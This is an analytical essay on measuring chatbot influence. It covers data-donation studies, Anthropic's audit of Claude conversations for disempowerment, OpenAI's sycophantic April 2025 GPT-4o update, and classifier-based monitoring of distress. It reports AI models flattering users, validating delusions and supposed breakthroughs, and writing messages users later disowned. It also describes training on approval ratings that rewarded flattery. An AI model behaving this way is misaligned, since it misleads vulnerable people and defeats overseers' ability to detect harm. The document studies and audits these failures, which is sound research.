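Karnam and colleagues recruited donors without asking about harm. Through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, they found 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Their collection, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns. The donors' histories covered 714 days on average.

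This record required more than one chat per user. WildChat, an older public collection, has more than 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of them have only one conversation in it. WildChat users also knew in advance that the service would share their chats, which may have changed what they wrote, whereas InVivoGPT donors wrote many of their messages long before the study began.

The long histories show changes that a user might not notice day to day. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, donors followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations, and this share later rose to almost 50%. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month grew from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share of ChatGPT's messages that used human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to 60%. The rate at which donors addressed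 it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%, so the change came mainly from the model.

Karnam and colleagues call followed suggestions successful "steering", but their measure covers much more than a consistent push in one direction. It counts any case in which ChatGPT ends a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information and the user goes along with it. For example, it would count a user telling ChatGPT how many guests are coming so that it can finish a recipe. The increase shows that ChatGPT took the initiative more often and that users responded. That could make steering easier, but it isn't evidence of steering. GPT-4o did the labelling, and on this task it matched the researchers' labels 75% of the time.

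Part of the trend may come from changes in the sample. Donors started using ChatGPT at different times, so the 2023 and 2025 averages cover partly different groups of people. The product also changed. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns and 13.7% of other turns, so better voice features could have increased companion use even if the model's written replies had stayed the same.

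Logs can also be compared with what people say about their habits. In the survey that accompanied InVivoGPT, 71% of donors said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, and 45% for medical advice. In the logs, health was the most common topic, with 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance with 9.4%. The survey figures are shares of donors, while the log figures are shares of conversations, so they can differ even if donors answered accurately. For example, a person who asks about homework every day and medicine once a month could truthfully report both uses but have few medical conversations. A proper test would count how many donors had at least one conversation on each subject, which Karnam and colleagues do not report.

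The gap seems wider on Character.AI. Only 11.8% of the 1,131 users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 who donated logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier labelled as companionship. Some of this difference arises because the figures measure different things, since a person can have a companionship conversation without using chatbots mainly for that purpose. The paper also reports a figure of 47.8% for people who had named another main purpose, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9% of all donors. The free-text descriptions are better evidence that the multiple-choice question missed some companionship use, because they come from the same people who answered it.

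Zaman and Hoque used a much larger collection of exports, from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, countries that most of this research leaves out. The exports were collected in February 2026 through Clickworker, another site for paid online work. They analysed 179,057 conversations from the 1,057 users who had written more than ten messages. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. Users had not explicitly requested more than 95% of the 7,051 memory notes in the files, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues found in a different group.

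Zaman and Hoque measured what users disclosed and what ChatGPT stored, not how its replies affected anyone. Their results do show that an auditor of influence would have to handle health information, even if the auditor was only interested in product recommendations. About 21 in a random sample of 100 of these conversations would contain somebody's health information.

### Who donates and who does not

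Even studies of ordinary users select their donors at several stages. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with an earlier donation study in which 4,600 people answered the eligibility questions and 2,884 qualified as established weekly users. The researchers later recontacted 767 people and received histories from 425. They call the people in their final analysis a "multiply selected cohort". All were also experienced online study participants, who may be more used to sharing information for money than most people.

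Usually nobody knows how the people who refused differ from those who agreed. Zhang and colleagues could find out, because all 1,131 participants had completed the same survey before 237 of them, or 21%, donated logs for an extra $20. A logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of donating while holding the others constant, found these differences:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Change in the odds of donating |
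|---|---|---|
| Single | +0.40 | 49% higher |
| More willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots (per point) | +0.38 | 46% higher |
| Longer use of Character.AI (per step) | +0.25 | 28% higher |
| Higher well-being (per point) | −0.19 | 17% lower |
| More intense use of chatbots (per point) | −0.57 | 43% lower |

The intensity score combines time spent with chatbots, the number of chatbots a person confides in, and statements such as "I feel out of touch" after a break from them. The paper's table and caption show that donors used chatbots less intensely, although its text says they used them more intensely. If the table and caption are right, the donated logs under-represent the most intense users.

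Zhang and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a Heckman correction, which uses two linked equations. The selection equation covers everyone in the survey and estimates each person's chance of donating. It assumes that people have a hidden willingness to donate, that its unexplained part follows a bell curve, and that those above a threshold donate. The outcome equation then predicts well-being from the donated chats, with an extra term for the donors' unusual willingness:

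λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of donating and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. In a group where 21% donate, λ is about 1.37, so the donors' unexplained willingness is on average 1.37 standard deviations above the group's mean. In a group where half donate, λ is about 0.80, because the donors are less unusual. If donors with a high λ also have lower well-being than their other characteristics predict, the model estimates that unexplained willingness is associated with lower well-being and adjusts its other estimates.

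After this correction, donors with a larger share of companionship chats still reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). The survey answers of all 1,131 people show the same pattern, which is reassuring because they include those who refused to donate. Neither result shows whether companionship chats make people unhappy or whether unhappy people seek them out.

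The correction is weak. Its selection equation uses only length of use, gender, age and relationship status, and omits intensity and self-disclosure, which strongly predicted who donated. The same four characteristics appear in the equation for well-being, so the model has no variable that affects donation but not well-being, and relies on the assumed bell curve to separate the two effects. Offering randomly chosen participants a larger payment would have helped, because it would change who donated without otherwise affecting their well-being.

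A Heckman correction for people who don't donate also doesn't correct for chats that donors withhold. Donors to the Character.AI study chose which conversations to share, and shared an average of about 20 sessions each. Someone could donate 20 cheerful adventures and withhold the one in which a character begged them not to leave. Full exports reduce this problem, but a person who objects to sharing one conversation may then refuse to donate at all.

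People whom a chatbot is currently steering may be the least likely to donate their logs. Those who have not noticed any influence have no reason to answer an advertisement about harm. In mid-May 2025, Brooks might have offered his log as proof of a mathematical breakthrough, but he is unlikely to have volunteered it as a case of delusion. Attachment could also deter donors, since many users in the Stanford-led study feared that someone would erase "their" chatbot and might see a researcher as a threat. Intense Character.AI users donated at a lower rate, which fits this explanation, though heavy use is not the same as being steered.

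In some of the evidence, people with lower well-being and those who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate their logs, so vulnerable users are not always left out. Donated logs may over- or under-represent these users depending on whether they feel that something is wrong. Donation can reach unhappy people who are willing to talk about it, but it is poorly suited to finding contented users whose opinions a chatbot is gradually changing.

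AI companies already store the logs of users who would never donate them. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful cases and of borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

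## Anthropic's audit of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can study its users' stored conversations without asking anyone to donate them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to label 1,499,397 conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The conversations were a random sample of consumer chats from one week in December 2025. Users did not have to volunteer, so the sample should include the contented users whom data donation tends to miss. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and two at the University of Toronto.

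### Three kinds of distortion and four warning signs

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure her to rank economic needs above the environment, which she would not otherwise do. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

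Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about his illness. Whether that power does harm depends on how the doctor uses it. They call the potential "actualized" when the conversation itself contains a sign that something went wrong, such as the user regretting a message or reporting that they acted on a false belief.

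The study rates every kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude lets a minor factual error pass | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | User occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | User regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | User systematically hands moral judgment to Claude |
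| Action distortion | User asks for direction on minor decisions | User delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

The first row describes Claude's conduct, while the other two mainly describe the user's. Someone who asks Claude to decide everything can therefore be rated "severe" even if Claude never pushes in a consistent direction, so these ratings do not measure steering.

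Four "amplifying factors", rated on the same scale, may make distortion more likely:

- Authority projection means treating Claude as a superior, in extreme cases as a "Master" or a god.
- Attachment means a strong emotional bond, such as a romance with Claude.
- Reliance and dependency means struggling to get through daily life without Claude.
- Vulnerability means a crisis, isolation or a major disruption in the user's life.

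None of the four counts as disempowerment by itself, because treating an expert as an authority is often sensible and a vulnerable user may get good advice.

### How Clio keeps staff from reading the chats

The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
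2. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated each remaining conversation for the three kinds of potential and the four factors. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the potential had been actualized.
3. Opus 4.5 wrote a short description of the behaviour behind each rating.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group.

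The last two stages follow Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Clio limits what analysts see (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first describes each conversation, leaving out private details. Another program represents the meaning of each description as a list of numbers and groups descriptions with similar lists. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private details. Analysts normally see only the summaries.

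Clio's definition of private information includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries. But Clio offers no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, and *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights* (2026) challenges its protection.

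The protection also depends on how Anthropic chooses to run Clio. When its safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. Testing Clio also required people to read chats. Reviewers compared 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests.

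Clio is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations with 2024 models. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because it reports only patterns that recur across many conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by rating the screened conversations one at a time and grouping them only afterwards, so a rare case could add to the count even if it resembled no other.

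### Fifty conversations to check the labels

To check Opus 4.5, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales. The conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had marked as severe.

Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Because there was only one human rater, the results also don't show how often two people would have disagreed.

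The screening model was tested separately on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. It wrongly removed about 12% of those to which Opus 4.5 gave any moderate or severe rating. The test used Opus 4.5's ratings as the reference rather than human ratings, so a conversation that both models misjudged would not count as a miss.

The summaries exposed one clear error by the classifier, which was supposed to find users who submitted to the AI. Among 539 conversations it labeled as moderate or severe authority projection, in the second most common type, users made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and say their figures give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

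### What the labels showed

Anthropic published the rates for all seven scales in its own summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
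| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily.

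The paper's abstract emphasises that severe cases occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together make up between 0.9% and 1.9% of the sample, depending on how much the three categories overlap. The study found moderate or severe potential for reality distortion in about 7,200 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 7,883 and for action distortion in 13,172.

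About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, although a chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure at about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations but had a rate below 1%, so an average over all of Claude's traffic understates the rate in these other topics.

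Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). These are roughly one in ten and one in fifty, respectively, of the conversations with at least moderate potential for the same kind of distortion. They detected no actualized value judgment distortion. They consider the figures a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the chat to say so. But the figures are a lower bound only if false alarms are rare, and the researchers checked these classifiers against just a handful of genuine examples.

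In the summaries of these conversations, reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement, and its most common subject was what someone outside the conversation was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emoji and the timing of texts as proof that another person was in love with the user. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending them. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later wrote, "it wasn't me".

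Users usually asked for these answers and seldom objected to them. Anthropic attributes the pattern to "people voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude going along with it. Users largely set the direction, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. In one group of conversations, which closely resembles the case of Allan Brooks, Claude praised users' supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics and cryptography as "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL". The study rated that group moderate, so the 0.076% figure excludes it.

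Other labels are harder to accept. One group labeled as having moderate action distortion potential asked for complete news articles that would evade AI detectors. It is not obvious that these users acted against their own values, though their readers may have reason to complain.

### False alarms among rare cases

When a pattern is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 0.076% of 100,000 conversations are truly severe, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in a thousand conversations that are not severe.

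| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 100 | 168 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 99,824 | 99,832 |
| Total | 76 | 99,924 | 100,000 |

Only 41% of the flags are correct, and the raw count suggests a prevalence of 0.168%, more than twice the true figure. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct it:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

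= (0.00168 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00076, or 0.076%

The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The same flags would give a prevalence of 0.02% if the auditor assumed a rate of 0.15%, and 0.13% if the auditor assumed a rate of 0.05%.

Opus 4.5 flagged 0.076% of conversations in the study, so its false-positive rate cannot have been higher than that. Even so, false positives could still affect the prevalence estimate. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.04%, the true prevalence would be about 0.04%, roughly half the published figure. With the same recall and no false positives, it would be about 0.084%.

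Confusion between neighbouring levels is the most likely source of error. The sample had about 6,100 conversations with moderate reality distortion potential, over five times as many as with severe potential. If a tenth of the conversations labelled severe were really moderate, the published figure would barely change. But if Opus 4.5 labelled a tenth of all truly moderate conversations severe, those mistakes could account for about half of its severe labels. A check that accepts any rating within one level cannot detect them.

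Fifty conversations are far too few to measure such small error rates. Even if a classifier made no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. It would be easier to read a random 200 of the 1,140 flagged conversations, which would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. The auditor could then correct the count as in the earlier companion-app example.

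But somebody would have to read 200 conversations that may be among the most intimate in the sample. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by checking their labels on conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons. The precision they measured may not hold for ordinary traffic, because a classifier's precision is higher where the pattern it looks for is more common.

### Two hundred conversations with one person

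The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Some conversations ran to more than 200 exchanges, which allowed the study to detect changes within them. Most reality distortion escalated as the conversation went on.

The 0.076% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people were affected. If every user had 200 conversations a year, for example, the same figure could mean that 15.2% of users had one severe conversation each, or that 0.076% of users had 200 each.

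A random sample of conversations is a poor way to find out which is closer to the truth. Suppose that an auditor reads 1% of conversations, chosen at random. The expected number from someone with 200 is two, but the chance of drawing at least two is only about 60%:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.60

The chance of drawing five or more, which might begin to show a trend, is about 5%.

The auditor could instead choose 1% of users and read all their conversations. With 10,000 users who have 200 conversations each, either method means reading 20,000 conversations. Choosing users gives 100 complete histories, in which the auditor could see a gradual change of belief or a growing dependence.

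This method is worse at finding users with rare problems. If one user in a thousand is in serious trouble, a sample of 100 people has a 90% chance of missing all of them. It also estimates prevalence across conversations less precisely, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. A sensible audit would use random conversations to estimate how common a pattern is, and a smaller set of complete histories to see how it develops.

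Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. A complete history is easier to trace to a person than one chat is. But the restriction is a choice, since Anthropic's safety staff can already link Clio's results to accounts. Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and that studying users could help.

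### A rise over time, and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used chats with user feedback to look further back. They labelled 563,612 of these chats, dated October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more abrupt. People also rated more conversations about sensitive subjects such as relationships and mental health, but this cannot fully explain the rise because the rates rose within those subjects too.

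Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave feedback. Better models could also have produced the rise by reducing complaints about failed tasks, without any increase in potentially disempowering conversations. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the share of potentially disempowering conversations rises from 3% to 4.3%. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations and that several probably contributed.

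User satisfaction is a poor test of influence, because someone who thinks Claude has revealed a conspiracy against him has good reason to click thumbs-up. In the same data, 79.8% of all ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. It was also higher in conversations with actualized reality distortion, in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

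Ratings fell well below average in conversations with signs of actualized action distortion. This follows partly from the definition, because the classifier looked for regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to leave a good rating. The ratings also don't prove that users prefer distortion, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

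If a company trained its models to earn thumbs-up ratings, it could still make these conversations more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a related risk with a preference model, which companies use in training to score answers by how well they match what people prefer. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so training on such scores probably would not remove the problem.

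One of the audit's examples shows that the standard is debatable. A tired user who has a report due and has not eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both answers advise eating first and then returning to the report. The grader marked the answer that gave direct orders as disempowering and approved the one that added that the user knew his own situation best. The preference model scored the answer with direct orders much higher, and many people in that position would probably prefer it too.

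### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic chose the question, the sample and the categories, and its own models did the labelling. Opus 4.5 had written about 13% of the conversations, and another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, about 62%. If the same flaw in training makes Claude flatter users and fail to recognise flattery, the labels would miss that flattery. One person's ratings of 50 conversations offer limited protection against this. Anthropic could check the labels without sharing the chats by running another company's openly available model on its own servers and comparing that model's labels with Claude's.

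Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating rules so that others can apply them to other chatbots. They expect the rates to differ between providers because the models behave differently and attract different users. Other researchers could use the prompts on donated logs, but they cannot check the 1.5 million conversations. The results also cannot be compared with OpenAI's prevalence figures for ChatGPT, which use different categories.

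Publishing the audit counts in Anthropic's favour, since the findings are unflattering and no outsider could have produced them. But the screening step excluded purely technical conversations, so the audit did not examine whether Claude steers programmers towards particular products.

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), counted people more carefully by keeping only one conversation per user. This reduced 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 to about 639,000, of which about 38,000 asked for personal guidance. A Claude model detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user had pushed back.

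Anthropic then used these patterns to write training scenarios for newer models. It tested the models by having them continue from the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training.

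These figures measure sycophancy in guidance conversations, not disempowerment potential in all conversations, so they do not show whether the rise seen in 2025 continued. They also do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Anthropic says it cannot answer those questions from transcripts, and proposes to interview people after they receive Claude's advice.

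## OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT

Over a few days in April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had tested the update, and most of the results looked good. The company soon withdrew it and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had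 been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions and through safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. The model did well on the test questions and users in the A/B test liked it, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.

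Some staff who had chatted with the model warned colleagues that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI went with the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

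The update reached all users by Friday, 25 April, and complaints began at once. ChatGPT told one user, who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples, including praise for someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

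The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same ratings to judge whether it had improved, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing. OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

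It is unclear whether OpenAI would have noticed the problem without the public complaints. The company writes that it spent the weekend monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but does not say what it learned from each. The flattery was also crude enough to joke about, and enough people received it at once to compare examples.

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's delusional spiral took place in May, after the rollback. An A/B test against the March version could not have revealed a fault that both versions shared.

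At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble was a run of emails to Altman in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that private conversations could go badly wrong for months while OpenAI routinely checked for other problems, though they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

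OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to announce subtle changes. Georgetown Law objected in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the flattering answers.

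### The studies with MIT Media Lab

OpenAI already had some tools for studying emotional conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined automated classification, a survey and a randomized trial. The collaboration also produced the classifiers that Steven Adler later ran on Brooks's chats.

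The study used 25 classifiers, each of which prompts a language model with a question. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. Twenty narrower ones check for details, such as whether ChatGPT called the user "honey". A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has detected something. This saves computation, but the narrow classifiers can't catch cases that the broad ones miss.

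OpenAI ran these classifiers about 36 million times on more than 3 million conversations, which no person read. The conversations came from users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for speaking with ChatGPT, so they do not represent all ChatGPT traffic. The researchers compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who were among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

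Power users' conversations contained more emotional content on every measure. But even among about 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English, most set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The rate rose steeply in the top tenth, passing half of conversations for a few people. A platform-wide average would hide this group.

The researchers also surveyed both groups through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 replies. OpenAI could link each reply to an account, so it could compare what people thought of ChatGPT with how they talked to it. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and more of their conversations contained affection or requests for support. These survey answers gave the classifiers some support from outside the transcripts. However, only about 400 respondents had held enough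 of their conversations in English for this comparison, and all of them had chosen to answer the survey.

Because conversations were linked to accounts, the researchers could also follow power users over time. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that set off a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group of users. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the increases.

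The randomized trial used questionnaires to test how ChatGPT's voice and the topic of conversation affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They were randomly assigned text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, along with personal topics, practical topics or no assigned topic. The trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers more than 300,000 messages.

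On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socialising less. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, either change might have happened without one. People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the required five minutes, so this finding is correlational. Heavy use may have led people to see less of their friends, or people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to ChatGPT.

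In an earlier sample of ordinary traffic, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations were more emotional. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. Without the trial, an auditor with only the logs might have concluded that the voice itself made people emotional.

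OpenAI was slow to act on the March 2025 finding about heavy users. Its safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, MIT Media Lab's longer text of the Times investigation, reports three employees' recollection that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm.

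### The October 2025 estimates

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users. It then analysed a sample of conversations for signs of distress and published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below shows the number of users estimated by multiplying the user percentages by 800 million weekly users, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* did.

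| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also cover only one week. The yearly total for suicidal intent could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed it every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

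The shares of messages are lower because people in distress also write about other things. The two kinds of rate are related as follows:

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user)

If the average account has 50 messages a week, the attachment figures imply that a flagged user has about ten flagged messages (0.03 ÷ 0.15 × 50), and the psychosis figures imply about seven. The second estimate is very rough because the published 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would give four to eleven messages.

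The same calculation does not work for suicide, because OpenAI used different definitions for the two columns. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. The share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so some of those messages may come from people not counted in the share of users.

None of the three percentages measures influence. Many people are already distressed when they turn to ChatGPT. Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Attachment to ChatGPT is closer to an effect of the product, but some of the attached users may have been looking for a companion from the start. OpenAI published no equivalent figures for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell whether the change of model made any of these signs less common.

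In a footnote, OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares its task to testing for a rare disease. It gives neither the precision nor the recall of its classifiers, and does not say whether the percentages are based on raw counts of flags or are corrected estimates. Readers therefore cannot correct the percentages themselves, and the true figures could be higher or lower.

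Measurements like these could still have been useful in April 2025 if OpenAI had made them on a large enough scale. If an update doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.14%, an A/B test with 10,000 people on each version would find, on average, about seven cases on the old version and 14 on the new one. But even if the two versions were equally safe, 21 cases would split at least that unevenly about 19% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the update was harmful. With a million people on each version, the expected numbers would be 700 and 1,400, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

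OpenAI also reported that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers in difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgments, which is fairly modest. If each expert had called half the answers undesirable, Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. The experts were judging the quality of ChatGPT's answers, so their agreement does not show that the classifiers had correctly identified users in distress.

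OpenAI's automated tests gave more favorable results. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers to hard mental health conversations rises from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version, a drop in failures of about 90%. The two results are not directly comparable because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o. But OpenAI used the same definitions of good and bad answers to train the model and to track its performance, which carries some of the risk it took with thumbs-up ratings in April. The experts' judgments therefore deserve more weight.

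### Demands for regular figures

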